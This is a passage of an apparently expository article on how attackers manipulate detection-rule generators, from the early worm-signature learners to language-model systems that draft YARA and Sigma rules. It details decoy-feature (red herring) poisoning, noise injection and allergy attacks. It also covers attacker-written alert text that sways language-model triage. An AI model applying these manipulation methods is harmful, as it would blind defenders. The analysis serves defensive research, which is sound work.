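# Attacker manipulation of language models that write detection rules

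## How detection rules are learned from samples

A detection rule, called a signature in older papers, is a written test that software applies to files, network traffic or logs to flag malicious activity. Antivirus scanners, network monitors and log-search systems run large sets of these rules, and new malware and intrusion methods require new ones. For a long time analysts wrote them, but in the early 2000s worms, programs that spread between machines over a network without human help, moved faster than analysts could write rules. Researchers responded with signature generators, programs that derive detection rules from samples of an attack. Security teams now increasingly use language models to draft rules from malware samples and published accounts of attacks.

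In both cases the attacker wrote the samples. An attacker who expects a program to learn a rule from the samples can design them so that the rule misses the attack or blocks harmless activity. From 2006 on, researchers worked out how to do this to signature generators, and most of the concepts for judging language models in the same role come from their analysis.

### What a rule looks like

YARA is a common language for rules about files. VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule*, the documentation from the malware-scanning service that maintains YARA, describes two main parts: a list of patterns to search for, which a rule may omit, and a condition, which every rule must have. Here is an invented rule for an invented piece of malware:

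```
rule Invented_Downloader
{
    strings:
        $url   = "/gate/checkin.php?id="
        $mutex = "Global\\qx_7731"
        $code  = { 8B 45 ?? 35 5A 5A 5A 5A }

    condition:
        filesize < 500KB and $code and ($url or $mutex)
}
```

The first string is part of a web address that the malware contacts. The second is a name that it registers with Windows so that two copies do not run at once. The third is a piece of machine code, written in hexadecimal, that loads a value and scrambles it with a fixed key; the two question marks stand for a byte of any value, as the YARA manual explains. The rule flags a file if it is smaller than 500 kilobytes and contains the machine code and at least one of the other two strings. It tests only the file's contents, so nobody has to run the file. The same syntax works in YARA-X, the successor to YARA. Alvarez (2025) announced the first stable version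 of YARA-X in *YARA-X is stable!* and put the original into maintenance.

A Sigma rule tests log events, such as the record of a program starting with a particular command line. SigmaHQ, the project behind the format, offers more than 3,000 rules that can be converted into the query languages of different log-search products. A Suricata rule tests network traffic. According to Suricata's *Rules Format*, it has an action that determines what happens on a match, options that give the specifics, and a header that specifies the protocol, addresses, ports and direction.

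Any such rule can miss malicious activity (a false negative) or flag or block benign activity (a false positive, or false alarm). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the condition above required only one of the three strings, the rule would miss fewer variants of the malware but match more harmless programs. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. An alert takes up an analyst's time, but some network monitors cut the connection or block all later traffic from the same address.

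### From samples to a rule

Several early attack papers targeted the signature generator described in *Polygraph* (2005). Newsome, Karp and Song designed it to detect polymorphic worms, which re-encode themselves at each infection so that successive copies have few bytes in common. They examined more than fifteen known software vulnerabilities and found that exploits for nearly all of them must contain some fixed bytes. For instance, one attack on the Apache web server sends a request with two "Host" lines, which the server joins in a space too small to hold them. The attacker can vary almost everything else in the request, but it must still contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and a value that redirects the server to the attacker's code. These are required features, meaning that the attack cannot work without them, so a rule built on them still matches however the worm re-encodes itself.

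Malware in files gives detection rules fewer fixed features to match. A virus that a user or another program starts from disk does not need to exploit a vulnerability, so its author can obfuscate every byte, as Newsome and colleagues note. For example, the malware's author can easily change the name in `$mutex` above.

*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes the general learning process, which has the same outline for worms and spam. An initial classifier sorts unlabelled samples into a malicious collection and a benign collection, which the early papers call the suspicious pool and the innocuous pool. For worms, each sample is a flow, the reassembled content of one network connection. A learner then compares the two collections and produces a rule that needs little enough computation to run on all traffic.

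Learning a classifier from samples first requires another classifier, which is too slow or makes too many errors for general use. TaintCheck, which monitors a running server and traces a hijack back to the input that caused it, identifies exploits very accurately but slows the server a great deal. A cruder classifier might flag every machine that opens more than a certain number of connections per second, and so pick up harmless traffic. Another might flag only machines that have previously scanned the network for targets, and so miss a worm that carries a ready-made target list. For spam, the initial classifier is usually the person reading the mail, whose time is valuable.

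Harmless flows can end up in the malicious collection, and attacks in the benign one. The benign collection can also be out of date and lack content that has since become common. For web traffic, Polygraph's benign collection consisted of 45,111 flows that its designers recorded over five days at a research laboratory. They counted false alarms on a separate ten-day record of 125,301 flows.

The learner works with features of the samples. In Polygraph, a feature is the presence of a particular string of bytes. The program considers only strings that are at least two bytes long and occur in at least three malicious samples, and it discards the rest of each sample. The resulting rule should have no misses and very few false alarms. The learner should also need few samples, because a worm keeps infecting machines while they are being collected. *Paragraph* also assumes, in the learner's favour,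 that when new samples arrive, the learner starts again from all the samples so far and not just from the latest batch. Newsome and colleagues argue that without this assumption, an attacker could keep the learner from ever settling on a correct rule.

### Conjunction rules and Bayes rules

A conjunction rule is a list of strings, and it matches any sample that contains all of them, in any order. In the simplest case, Polygraph builds one by keeping every string that occurs in all the samples of the malicious collection. From copies of the Apache worm, it produced a list of fragments of an ordinary web request ("GET", "HTTP/1.1", two "Host:" lines, some colons and line breaks) and the two bytes FF BF, which are part of the address that redirects the server.

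Each of these strings is poor evidence on its own. "HTTP/1.1" with its line break flagged 92.5% of the harmless requests in the ten-day record, and FF BF flagged 0.008%. A rule requiring all the strings flagged 0.0024%, or three of 125,301 requests, and a variant that also required them in a fixed order flagged one. None of these rules missed a copy of the worm.

The simple method ignores why a string recurs, and it fails badly with very few samples. When Polygraph learned rules from two copies of the worm, the rules included strings that those copies shared by coincidence, and the rules missed every other copy. With three or more copies, the program found the correct rule in every trial. An attacker can deliberately cause the same error with a decoy feature, a property added to a sample only to mislead whoever writes the rule. Using more samples corrects errors caused by coincidence, but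 it may not correct those caused by a decoy that the attacker puts into every sample.

A list of strings common to all samples also fails if a stray benign flow or a second, unrelated worm gets into the malicious collection, because the samples may then have little in common. Polygraph handles this by grouping the samples. Each sample starts as its own group. The program determines the rule that each pair of groups would produce if merged, merges the pair whose rule flags the smallest share of the benign collection, and repeats this until every possible merge would cause too many false alarms. Each remaining group with at least three samples then yields a rule. Unlike in the simple method, the benign collection directly affects which rules are produced.

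A Bayes rule gives each string a score and flags a sample if the total passes a threshold. Let *t* be the share of malicious samples that contain a string and *s* the share of benign samples that contain it. The score is then log(*t*/*s*), so a string that is equally common in both collections scores zero and a string that is rare in benign traffic scores high. (For *s* Polygraph uses the measured share or a calculated chance of random occurrence, whichever is larger, to hold down false alarms.) The program adds up the scores of the strings in a sample, counting each string once. Adding them is strictly correct only if the strings occur independently of one another within each class, an assumption that Newsome and colleagues regard as roughly true in many practical cases. For the Apache worm the scores were:

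| String | Score |
|---|---|
| line break | 0.0000 |
| colon and space | 0.0000 |
| "Host: " on a new line | 0.0022 |
| "GET " | 0.0035 |
| " HTTP/1.1" and line break | 0.1108 |
| bytes FF BF | 3.1517 |
| **Threshold** | **1.9934** |

A request that contains everything the rule looks for except FF BF scores 0.1165, far below the threshold, while FF BF alone exceeds it. The rule therefore effectively tests for those two bytes, and it flagged the same 0.008% of harmless requests as the single string did.

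The user sets a maximum false-alarm rate, and the program picks the threshold that misses the fewest malicious samples without exceeding that rate on the benign ones. In the Polygraph tests the limit was 0.001%, which permits no false alarms in the benign collection of 45,111 flows. The rule still produced about ten on the later ten-day record. The limit holds only for the traffic in the collection, and other traffic can differ even without tampering.

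A Bayes rule doesn't require every string to match, so it can detect a worm even when some copies lack some of the strings. It can also tolerate some benign samples in the malicious collection without grouping the samples first, but Polygraph includes a string in a Bayes rule only if at least 20% of that collection contains it. When its designers added enough ordinary flows to bring the worm below 20% of the collection, the rule no longer included the worm's strings and missed every copy.

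*Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006) builds something close to a conjunction rule by adding one string at a time. Each step adds the string that keeps the most malicious samples matching, as long as the strings chosen so far together match no more than a set share of the benign collection. That limit is 15% at the first step and halves at each later step. The program then compares the lists of different lengths it has built and outputs the one that scores best on matching malicious samples and not matching benign ones.

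### What an attacker controls

Proofs that a learning algorithm will find a good classifier tend to assume that the examples are random, or that a helpful teacher chose them to speed up learning. Newsome and colleagues observed in *Paragraph* that a program learning from worms has a malicious teacher, and they distinguished three powers such a teacher may have.

One way an attacker can influence the learned rule is by changing the features of real attack samples. The attacker has to keep the features the attack requires but can change the rest freely. Worm authors already had well-known techniques for hiding or varying the features they could. Adding features had received less attention. The red herring attack relies on this by putting decoy features into real samples until the rule depends on them, then leaving them out of later samples.

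An attacker may also be able to make the initial classifier put false samples in the malicious collection, which is known as noise injection. If the classifier flags machines that open many connections, for example, the attacker can open many connections and send attack-free flows containing whatever strings the attacker wants the learner to train on.

Finally, the attacker can place samples in the benign collection. These may be real attacks, sent in a way that the initial classifier misses, or harmless traffic containing strings that a good rule would use. Both kinds make those strings look more common in benign activity, so a sound rule appears likely to cause false alarms. Instead of trying to evade detection, an attacker may also try to induce a rule that blocks benign activity, which is called an allergy attack.

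*Paragraph* concentrates on an attacker who needs to control only real attack samples. Newsome and colleagues call this a "delusive" adversary: every sample is correctly labelled, and the attacker misleads the learner only through what the malicious samples contain. An accurate initial classifier, such as one that watches whether a flow really takes over a server, keeps false samples out of the malicious collection, but it does not stop a delusive adversary, whose samples really do take over the server. Similarly, proof that a file is malware does not show a rule writer which of its strings the malware needs.

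Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of worm samples in the malicious collection that Hamsa's rule fails to cover, whatever the attacker writes into the parts of the worm that the exploit does not need. They assume that the required strings are sufficiently uncommon in normal traffic, that the attacker cannot change how often strings occur there or choose which normal flows enter the malicious collection, and that the collected worm samples are a random draw from all the worm's flows. A delusive adversary who alters the worm after the rule is in place violates this last assumption without mislabelling any sample.

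Newsome and colleagues suggested three defences against maliciously constructed samples: find learning algorithms that tolerate them, train on malicious samples that do not come from a malicious source, or have the learner analyse what the features in a sample mean. Existing generators treated samples as opaque "bags of bits". Human analysts routinely consider what the features mean when they read a sample, and a language model can at least attempt this. Polygraph and Hamsa cannot, because they only count strings.

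## How language models write detection rules

A system that writes detection rules with a language model is usually a chain of ordinary programs that calls the model at one or more points. Programs collect samples or reports, cut them into pieces and choose which pieces the model will see. The model drafts a rule, sometimes with related documents in its prompt. A compiler or a second model then checks the draft and returns it for repair, and some systems run the rule on stored data before anyone deploys it. An attacker who wants to steer the rule has to get data into this chain, which is easier at some stages than at others.

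### What an outsider can write

An outsider here is someone with no access to the defender's machines or accounts.

| Stage | An outsider can write | An outsider normally cannot write |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Malware, malicious emails and attack traffic; public threat reports | Private incident records; analysts' labels |
| Feature extraction | The strings, code, names, metadata and images inside a sample or report | The program that chooses among them |
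| Retrieval | Public web pages and, subject to review, open rule collections | The defender's own rules and guidance |
| Drafting | Any part of a sample or report that reaches the prompt | The instructions in the prompt |
| Repair | Sample text that survives in the draft or in the model's notes | The compiler |
| Testing | The malicious samples; public software and incoming mail that serve as benign data | Analysts' labels; logs of attacks that the defender staged |
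| Deployment | Nothing directly | Approval, and what the software does on a match |

Collection and feature extraction are the stages most exposed to manipulation, because the attacker wrote every genuine sample. Many samples are too long for the model's prompt, so an ordinary program decides what to leave out. If the program leaves out a required feature, the model cannot put that feature in the rule, however well it analyzes the rest.

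The system in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) uses a description of the attack to find a similar Sigma rule in a library, then gives that rule to the model as a template. If the library is private, outsiders can't edit the templates, but whoever writes the description can still influence which one the search returns.

In the same system, a second model judges whether the draft detects the attack described, and returns comments for up to five rounds. It compares the rule with the description, so a rule that reproduces a false description would pass. Testing rules on data can catch more errors. The system in *GenTI* (2026) measures each draft's detection and false-alarm rates, gives the results to the model, and finally discards any rule that fails a check of syntax, logic or false alarms. But a rule that depends on a decoy feature can still pass if every test sample contains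 the decoy.

Many designs assume that somebody has already separated the attack from unrelated data. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) instead starts from noisy recordings of the traffic malware produces in a sandbox, an isolated test machine.

Systems also differ in whether a person approves the rule. *GRIDAI* (2025) describes its workflow as fully automated. Its agents decide whether an incoming web attack is new or a variant of a known one, then write a new rule or repair an existing one to match. The number of rules alone can make human review impractical. The system in *Trident* (2026), for example, produced 13,998 rules from the behaviour reports of 4,307 malware samples.

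### Rules from malware samples

*Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleLLM, which writes rules for detecting malicious open-source packages. The samples came from PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The attacker writes everything in a malicious package, including its code and its metadata (name, version, description, author and list of dependencies).

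RuleLLM first groups similar code by splitting the source into short segments, converting them into numerical vectors with a model trained on code, and clustering the results. It discards any cluster whose members are too dissimilar, then cuts the code in each remaining cluster into blocks such as functions and classes. The language model receives several similar blocks at once, with instructions to look for suspicious file operations, network connections, encryption, and attempts to gain privileges or avoid analysis. The model then writes an analysis and a draft rule, either in YARA or for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for structural patterns.

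As with Polygraph, comparing several samples makes rules less likely to depend on incidental features of one file. However, a single attacker may have written every block in the cluster.

In a second pass, the model compares the draft with its own analysis and merges overlapping rules. An agent then compiles the result. If compilation fails, the agent uses the error messages to try to fix the rule, up to five times. Compilation is the only check that does not depend on the model's judgement. RuleLLM does not test rules on harmless packages before releasing them.

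Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,633 distinct malicious packages and 500 of the most downloaded legitimate ones. Using GPT-4o, it produced 452 YARA rules and 311 Semgrep rules. Together, the rules flagged 91.8% of the malicious packages (the recall), and 85.2% of the packages they flagged were malicious (the precision). The precision makes the rules look better than they are, because more than three-quarters of the test packages were malicious. The two figures imply that the rules flagged about 260 of the 500 legitimate packages, which is consistent with the reported accuracy of 81.4%. A repository that used such rules to block packages would block about half of its most popular software.

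The comparison with existing rules is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report 35.0% precision and 23.4% recall for a collection of 4,574 human-written YARA rules. On the same packages, those figures would mean about 710 false alarms among 500 legitimate packages, so the precision and recall can't come from the same count.

Most of the YARA rules were narrow, and about 80% matched fewer than ten malicious packages each. Ten rules matched more than 100, including one for fake version numbers (568 packages) and one for servers that control malware (185). The Semgrep rules were broader. Only 40% matched fewer than ten packages, but nearly 40 rules had a precision close to zero.

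Another 65 YARA rules and 62 Semgrep rules matched no malicious packages. Zhang and colleagues do not say that they tested the rules on different packages from those used to write them. If they used the same ones, these 127 rules failed even on the malware they were written from, which a single test run would have revealed.

In a test on malware variants, RuleLLM wrote YARA rules from two packages in each cluster of similar malware, and these rules detected 90.32% of the other packages overall. This is better evidence that the rules work on new samples than a test on the packages used to write them, but the people who wrote the variants were not trying to evade these particular rules.

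Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. The model alone reached 62.9% precision and 56.8% recall. Adding only the compile-and-repair step raised these to 79.2% and 84.3%, most of the total improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from repairing rules that did not compile, and a compiler cannot check whether the malware needs the strings in a rule.

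Alibaba Cloud's system for compiled malware does much more selection before the model chooses. *LLMDYara*, a presentation by Wang, Liu and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference, describes a program that extracts strings and functions from the malware. The program filters the strings against benign samples, removes functions recognised as common library code, and ranks the remaining functions by signs of importance, such as calls to sensitive system functions, links to the malware's starting point, and size.

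A model the team fine-tuned for the task chooses among the remaining strings and describes what the functions do. In one example, it identifies a function that decrypts data with a changing key and marks the part that does the decryption. An ordinary program finds the corresponding machine code and puts wildcards in place of values that are likely to vary. The resulting pattern tests for an operation the malware performs. The malware's author can still rewrite that code, but doing so is harder than changing a name. If the strings are encrypted and the functions unreadable, the system uses a fingerprint of the file instead.

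Wang and colleagues wrote rules from 17,435 samples in 151 malware families, tested them on 58,156 other samples, and compared them with rules from the older generators AutoYara and yarGen. They also counted false alarms on 2.3 million benign files, enough to reveal rare errors. A rule that flags one harmless file in 100,000 would probably flag none of the 500 packages in the RuleLLM test, but about 23 of these files. The malware was written before the rules, so the test does not measure how well they detect malware from attackers who have adapted to them.

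### Rules from a single email

The email-security company Sublime Security has a language-model system, ADÉ, that writes detection rules starting from one malicious message. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes ADÉ and compares its rules with those written by the company's own experts.

The sender writes most of what ADÉ examines, including the text, links, attachments and many of the headers. ADÉ also uses information that the sender cannot edit, such as the company's existing rules, its notes on attackers' methods, and records of how often a sender has written to the organisation. It drafts a rule in the company's query language, checks the syntax and confirms that the rule matches the original email. It then runs the rule on past mail, and other model-based agents review the matches for false alarms. ADÉ revises the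 rule until the results are acceptable, and a human reviewer then decides whether to approve it.

For the comparison, Bertiger and colleagues took rules that experts had written for the company's production service. They removed one rule at a time from ADÉ's library and gave ADÉ a single email that the missing rule would have caught. They ran both versions on about 45,000 emails that the company had received for analysis over 14 days, using labels from experts. They report results for 11 pairs of rules:

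| Target of the rule | Human rule: malicious emails / false alarms | ADÉ rule: malicious emails / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 |
| PDF asking the victim to telephone | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 |
| Script in an image inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 |
| Fake photo share | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 |
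| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 |
| Five other targets together | 188 / 5 | 111 / 0 |
| **Total** | **3,345 / 66** | **740 / 16** |

ADÉ's rules caught 22% as many malicious emails as the experts' rules did, counting an email twice if it matched two rules. Precision was about 98% for both. ADÉ nearly equalled the experts on scripts hidden in images and caught more Coinbase scams than they did, but it caught only about 2% as many emails with mismatched reply addresses or fake voicemail notices. Bertiger and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since the experts had many emails to work from and wanted to cover a whole type of behaviour.

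Their overall score for a rule doesn't reflect much of this gap because it doesn't penalize the rule for malicious emails it misses. The score is the average of the share of flagged emails that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and caught by no other rule. ADÉ's voicemail rule therefore scored 0.917 against 0.826 for the human rule, although it caught six malicious emails and the human rule caught 304.

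The evaluation also includes a "brittleness" score, which Bertiger and colleagues calculate from the text of the rule. A higher score means a more brittle rule. Exact matches on addresses, domains or file hashes raise the score, while reputation checks and approximate matching lower it. ADÉ's rules scored between 66.5 and 71.7, and the human rules between 59.8 and 72.5. This is a reasonable comparison of style, but Bertiger and colleagues did not test whether changing an email would let it evade the rules, and they name tests with automatically altered attacks as future work.

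An example in their paper shows why such tests matter. ADÉ's rule for detecting a script in an image inside an attached email also requires the attached email to contain the recipient's address. Many such attacks may include the address, but the script can probably run without it. A sender who left it out would evade the rule.

### Rules from threat reports

A rule is easier to draft from a threat report than from samples, which come with no explanation. The report states what the attacker did and often lists addresses to block, but the rule writer then depends on whoever wrote it.

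*LLMCloudHunter* (Schwartz, Benshimol and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes the web address of a report on an attack against Amazon's cloud and produces Sigma rules. It downloads the page, removes advertising and sections such as recommendations, and has GPT-4o convert the images into text. For each paragraph, the model lists the attacker's cloud operations several times, and the system keeps those that appear often enough. The model then drafts rules, and later steps correct the format, merge rules and remove duplicates. Repeating the extraction protects against random errors by the model, but a false statement in the report would probably produce the same false extraction each time.

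Near the end, the system searches the full report for internet addresses and for the names programs use to identify themselves to a server, and adds them to the rules as a further condition. One published rule is meant to detect downloads of a file that holds information about a company's cloud infrastructure, but it matches only downloads from four listed addresses. An attacker can download the file from a fifth address without matching the rule. The added condition reduces false alarms, but it makes the rule depend on details that the attacker can change and that the report's author may have wrong.

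Schwartz and colleagues tested the system on 12 reports that their own team had annotated. It extracted cloud operations with 92% precision and 98% recall, and addresses and program names with 99% precision and 98% recall. Of the 122 rules, 121 compiled into queries for Splunk, a log-search product. Without the step that reads images, recall across all kinds of extracted information fell by about 15%, so text in images affected the output. These results measure how accurately the rules reproduce the reports. Schwartz and colleagues did not run the rules on logs, so they could not measure missed attacks or false alarms.

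In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft run the rules that models write. They carried out attacks based on 37 public reports and reference rules in an isolated cloud environment, and recorded logs of both the attacks and benign activity. In each of 50 tasks, a model acting as an agent receives a short description of what to detect. It can search the reports, look up known attack techniques and existing Sigma rules, and run queries on the logs. It then submits a Sigma rule and a working query.

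The score runs from 0 to 1. Detection quality makes up 65% of it, based on how accurately the query picks out the attack's log entries and on another model's assessment of the Sigma rule. The rest is for intermediate steps, such as finding a relevant report and examining the right logs. Of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest (0.637) and o4-mini lowest (0.360). The average was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for cloud attacks, all of which required the agent to connect several steps across different logs.

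Chakraborty and colleagues also tested five of the models without the tools for reading reports, and total scores fell by between 0.077 and 0.150. Their breakdown of the scores supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the reports are essential for good detection rules. Up to 0.125 of the total score is for finding a relevant report, which no agent can do without the tools. Detection quality, measured on its own scale of 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. One likely reason is that the task already describes the behaviour to look for and the agent can examine logs of the attack.

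If so, a misleading report might have little effect on an agent that can compare it with real records. The benchmark does not test this, because the team chose reports whose attacks it could reproduce accurately. In practice, a defender who has just read about a new attack often has no logs of it.

In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) fine-tuned two small models on examples from 3,635 rules in the public SigmaHQ repository, so that analysts can draft rules on computers with no internet connection. Before training, they removed rules with an invalid structure or unsuitable length. Such a filter would not remove a well-formed rule with misleading logic, so protection against such rules depends on the people who maintain the repository.

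Davaslioglu and Kompella kept 188 rules out of training and asked each model to write them from descriptions. The better of their two models scored 8.17 out of 10, compared with 4.61 before fine-tuning and 7.88 for gpt-oss:20b, the strongest general-purpose model in the test. However, gpt-oss:20b also scored the rules, and the researchers didn't test them on logs. The prompts contained hints from the reference rule, including field names, typical values and the structure of the condition. The result therefore shows that a small model can complete a rule when an analyst supplies much of the content, but it isn't evidence about whether the model can write one from a raw report.

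A detection rule can pass a syntax check and still be wrong. In one example, the task was to detect the program curl reading local files. A correct rule tests for both curl and a particular prefix in the command. The draft from gpt-oss:20b tested only for the prefix, so it would also match unrelated programs, but it received full marks for syntax.

### Experiments with planted inputs

None of these evaluations includes an attacker who knows that a model will write the rule and prepares the input accordingly. Researchers could test this by putting a decoy feature into malware samples, or a false statement into a report, and running a complete rule-writing system on the altered input, including any repair and testing. They would then measure how often the finished rule misses later attacks and how often it flags benign activity. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this,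 though companies may have run such tests privately.

The closest result is about handling alerts that rules have already raised. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's computer systems and had language models decide which alerts to close as harmless. Their instructions were to treat every field in an alert as untrusted data. The models removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, but they also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker wrote an innocent explanation into fields such as the reason for a change.

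Canale's experiment shows that text from an attacker can change a model's security judgement despite an explicit warning, but it does not give an error rate for rule writing. A mistaken rule affects all the activity the software later checks, whereas a mistaken decision about an alert affects one case. However, a rule writer can test a draft on stored data before deployment, which might catch the error.

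## Decoy features that make a rule miss the attack

Newsome and colleagues described two red herring attacks on Polygraph's simple conjunction rule, which requires every string that all the malicious samples share. They calculated how many attacks the resulting rules would miss, and tested one of the two red herring attacks on Polygraph.

### Random decoys

In the randomized red herring attack, the attacker chooses α decoys and puts each one into each copy of the worm independently with probability *p*. Some decoys will happen to occur in every copy the learner collects, and the rule it writes will require them as if they were part of the attack. A later copy that lacks any one of them gets past the rule.

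Let *s* be the number of samples the learner has. A given decoy occurs in all of them with probability p^s, so the rule contains α·p^s decoys on average. If a rule contains σ decoys, a new copy has all of them with probability p^σ, and the rule misses it otherwise. Newsome and colleagues put the average number of decoys in place of σ, which gives the miss rate

```
F = 1 − p^(α · p^s)
```

This is an approximation, because the number of decoys in the rule varies from one set of samples to another. The exact average is no harder to work out. A decoy causes a miss if it occurs in all *s* samples but not in the new copy, which has probability p^s(1 − p). The rule matches the new copy only if none of the α decoys does this, so

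```
F = 1 − (1 − p^s · (1 − p))^α
```

The exact figure is lower, since chance gives some rules few decoys and those rules match far more copies. For ten decoys and *p* = 0.5, the two formulas give these miss rates:

| Samples | Approximate formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 82.3% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 14.6% |

A rule learned from one sample contains five decoys on average, and a new copy has only a 1 in 32 chance of containing all five. Most rules learned from five samples contain no decoys. The approximation is very close when there are hundreds of decoys.

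The attacker has to choose *p* in advance. With a low value, the rule misses many copies at first, but few decoys remain in it after many samples. With a high value, more decoys enter the rule and stay there longer, but each new copy is more likely to contain them and match the rule. Newsome and colleagues set the derivative of the formula to zero and find that the best value for a given *s* is p = e^(−1/s). The miss rate is then F = 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)), so for an attacker who guesses *s* correctly, it depends only on α/s, the ratio of decoys to samples.

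For 400 decoys, the approximate formula gives:

| *p* | 10 samples | 100 samples | 500 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% | 14% |

To check the formula, Newsome and colleagues used a real exploit for a web server called ATPhttpd and filled the attack code with random bytes to imitate thorough re-encoding. The exploit needs 800 bytes of padding to overflow the server's memory. They turned this padding into 400 two-byte decoys, so the request did not get any longer. Each decoy had a fixed value with probability *p* and a random value otherwise. Polygraph learned a rule from *s* copies of the exploit, and the researchers tested the rule on 1,000 new copies. The measured miss rates followed the formula for both values of *p* tested, 0.900 and 0.995. An attacker who wanted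 more decoys could add lines to the web request to hold them.

### Dropping decoys one at a time

The dropped red herring attack does more damage, but the attacker must know when the defenders have updated their rule. Every early copy of the worm contains all α decoys, so the learner writes a rule that requires all of them. Once the rule is in force, the attacker leaves out one decoy, and the rule misses every new copy. When the learner collects a copy without that decoy, it issues a rule that no longer requires it, and the attacker leaves out another. If every new sample leads to a new rule at once, the rules miss every new copy until the learner has α samples and catch every copy after that.

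The attacker's timing doesn't have to be exact. Dropping a decoy before the new rule appears wastes it, but waiting longer than necessary does the attacker little or no harm.

Newsome and colleagues simulated how this would affect a worm spreading among a million vulnerable machines, with a learner monitoring 1,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. The worm tries addresses at random, so it makes about 4.3 million attempts for every sample that reaches the learner. While the rule misses everything, the worm infects about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable machines per sample. A faster worm also delivers samples to the learner faster, so its speed doesn't change this percentage.

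Without decoys, the simulated learner needs five samples. The worm infects 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%, before the correct rule stops it. With 400 dropped decoys, it infects 330,000 machines, or 33%. With 400 random decoys and *p* = 0.999, it infects 305,000.

The 33% depends almost entirely on the ratio of decoys to watched addresses. If each round infects 0.1% of the machines still uninfected, 67% remain uninfected after 400 rounds. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 decoys would let the worm reach 63% of the machines. If the learner watched 10,000 addresses, 400 decoys would let the worm reach only about 4%.

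The simulation mostly favours the defender. It assumes that the learner recognises every attack it sees and that new rules reach every machine instantly. In practice each update takes time, and a worm with α dropped decoys can spread freely for at least α times as long as one update takes. The worm could also spread more cleverly, for instance by trying each address only once and starting with those that defenders probably don't watch.

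### Grouping samples and shortening rules

Polygraph groups samples in a way that copes with stray benign traffic, but this does not help against decoys. Suppose one group of worm samples shares decoys 1, 2 and 3, and another shares decoys 2, 3 and 4. If Polygraph merges the groups, the rule requires decoys 2 and 3 along with the worm's required features. If it keeps them separate, it produces two rules, and a new copy of the worm can match one only if it contains decoys 2 and 3 plus either 1 or 4, so splitting the samples can only add misses.

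Hamsa does better than Polygraph because its rules are shorter. According to Newsome and colleagues, Hamsa stops adding strings once the rule causes few enough false alarms on the benign collection. With 400 random decoys, *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, Hamsa's rule missed 5% of new copies and Polygraph's missed 70%. The formula implies that Polygraph's rule contained about 242 decoys, whereas about ten decoys would cause a 5% miss rate.

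The complete system may not keep that advantage. Li and colleagues describe a final step in which Hamsa finds all the strings common to the malicious samples that match its rule, and uses them to make the rule more specific. This lowers false alarms without missing any of the samples already collected. But if the samples share 242 decoys, the step would presumably add them all to the rule and bring back most of the misses. Newsome and colleagues do not mention this step in their analysis.

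Hamsa also resists the simplest form of the dropped attack, provided that the attacker cannot predict which decoys it will choose. When several strings are equally good candidates, the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, which Newsome and colleagues did not find defined in the Hamsa paper. Li and colleagues do say that they prefer longer strings when two finished rules score the same. If the program also applied that preference to single strings, an attacker could influence the order through the length of the decoys. An attacker who can inject noise can influence the order more reliably by making some decoys more common than others in the false samples. Hamsa will then probably choose the most common one first, and *n* false samples can force up to *n* rounds of relearning.

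A cruder method, which may work without prediction, is to leave out a random half of all the decoys at once. If a rule contains five decoys, the new copies will lack at least one of them about 97% of the time. But the attacker would run out of decoys after eight or nine updates instead of 400. This is an inference from how the rules work, and neither paper tests it.

### Setting the threshold on benign data

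Whether decoys can defeat a Bayes rule depends on which data the learner uses to set the threshold that a sample's total score must pass.

For example, Polygraph's Bayes rule for the Apache worm has a threshold of 1.99, and the worm's required features score 3.27 in total. Suppose the attacker adds ten decoys that never occur in benign traffic and that each score 3. Every malicious sample now scores about 33. To minimise false alarms, a learner might set the threshold just low enough to flag all of these samples, at about 33. A copy of the worm without one of the decoys would then score about 30 and escape detection. After the learner next updates the rule, the attacker could leave out another decoy.

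Polygraph instead sets the threshold as low as the limit on false alarms in the benign collection allows. The decoys don't occur in that collection, so the benign scores don't change and the threshold stays at 1.99. A copy without the decoys still scores 3.27, so the rule flags it. Random decoys are just as ineffective, because they raise the scores of malicious samples by varying amounts without changing the threshold. If anything, they make the worm easier to detect. Newsome and colleagues say that the designers chose this way of setting the threshold specifically to prevent the dropped attack.

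It works only if the required features score above the threshold without help from the decoys. The Apache worm meets this condition because of two unusual bytes, but the resulting rule flags about three times as many harmless requests as the conjunction rule does. The decoys must also be absent from the benign collection. The correlated outlier attack on Bayes rules uses strings that occur together in a small share of benign traffic, which can raise the benign scores too.

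### Limits on any learner

Decoys defeat Polygraph's conjunction rules completely, Hamsa's partly, and Polygraph's Bayes rules hardly at all. Learning theory limits how well any algorithm can resist them. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses a learner that receives one sample at a time, predicts its class, and then finds out whether the prediction was right. An adversary may choose the samples and their order. The learner's performance is measured by the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force, counting both misses and false alarms.

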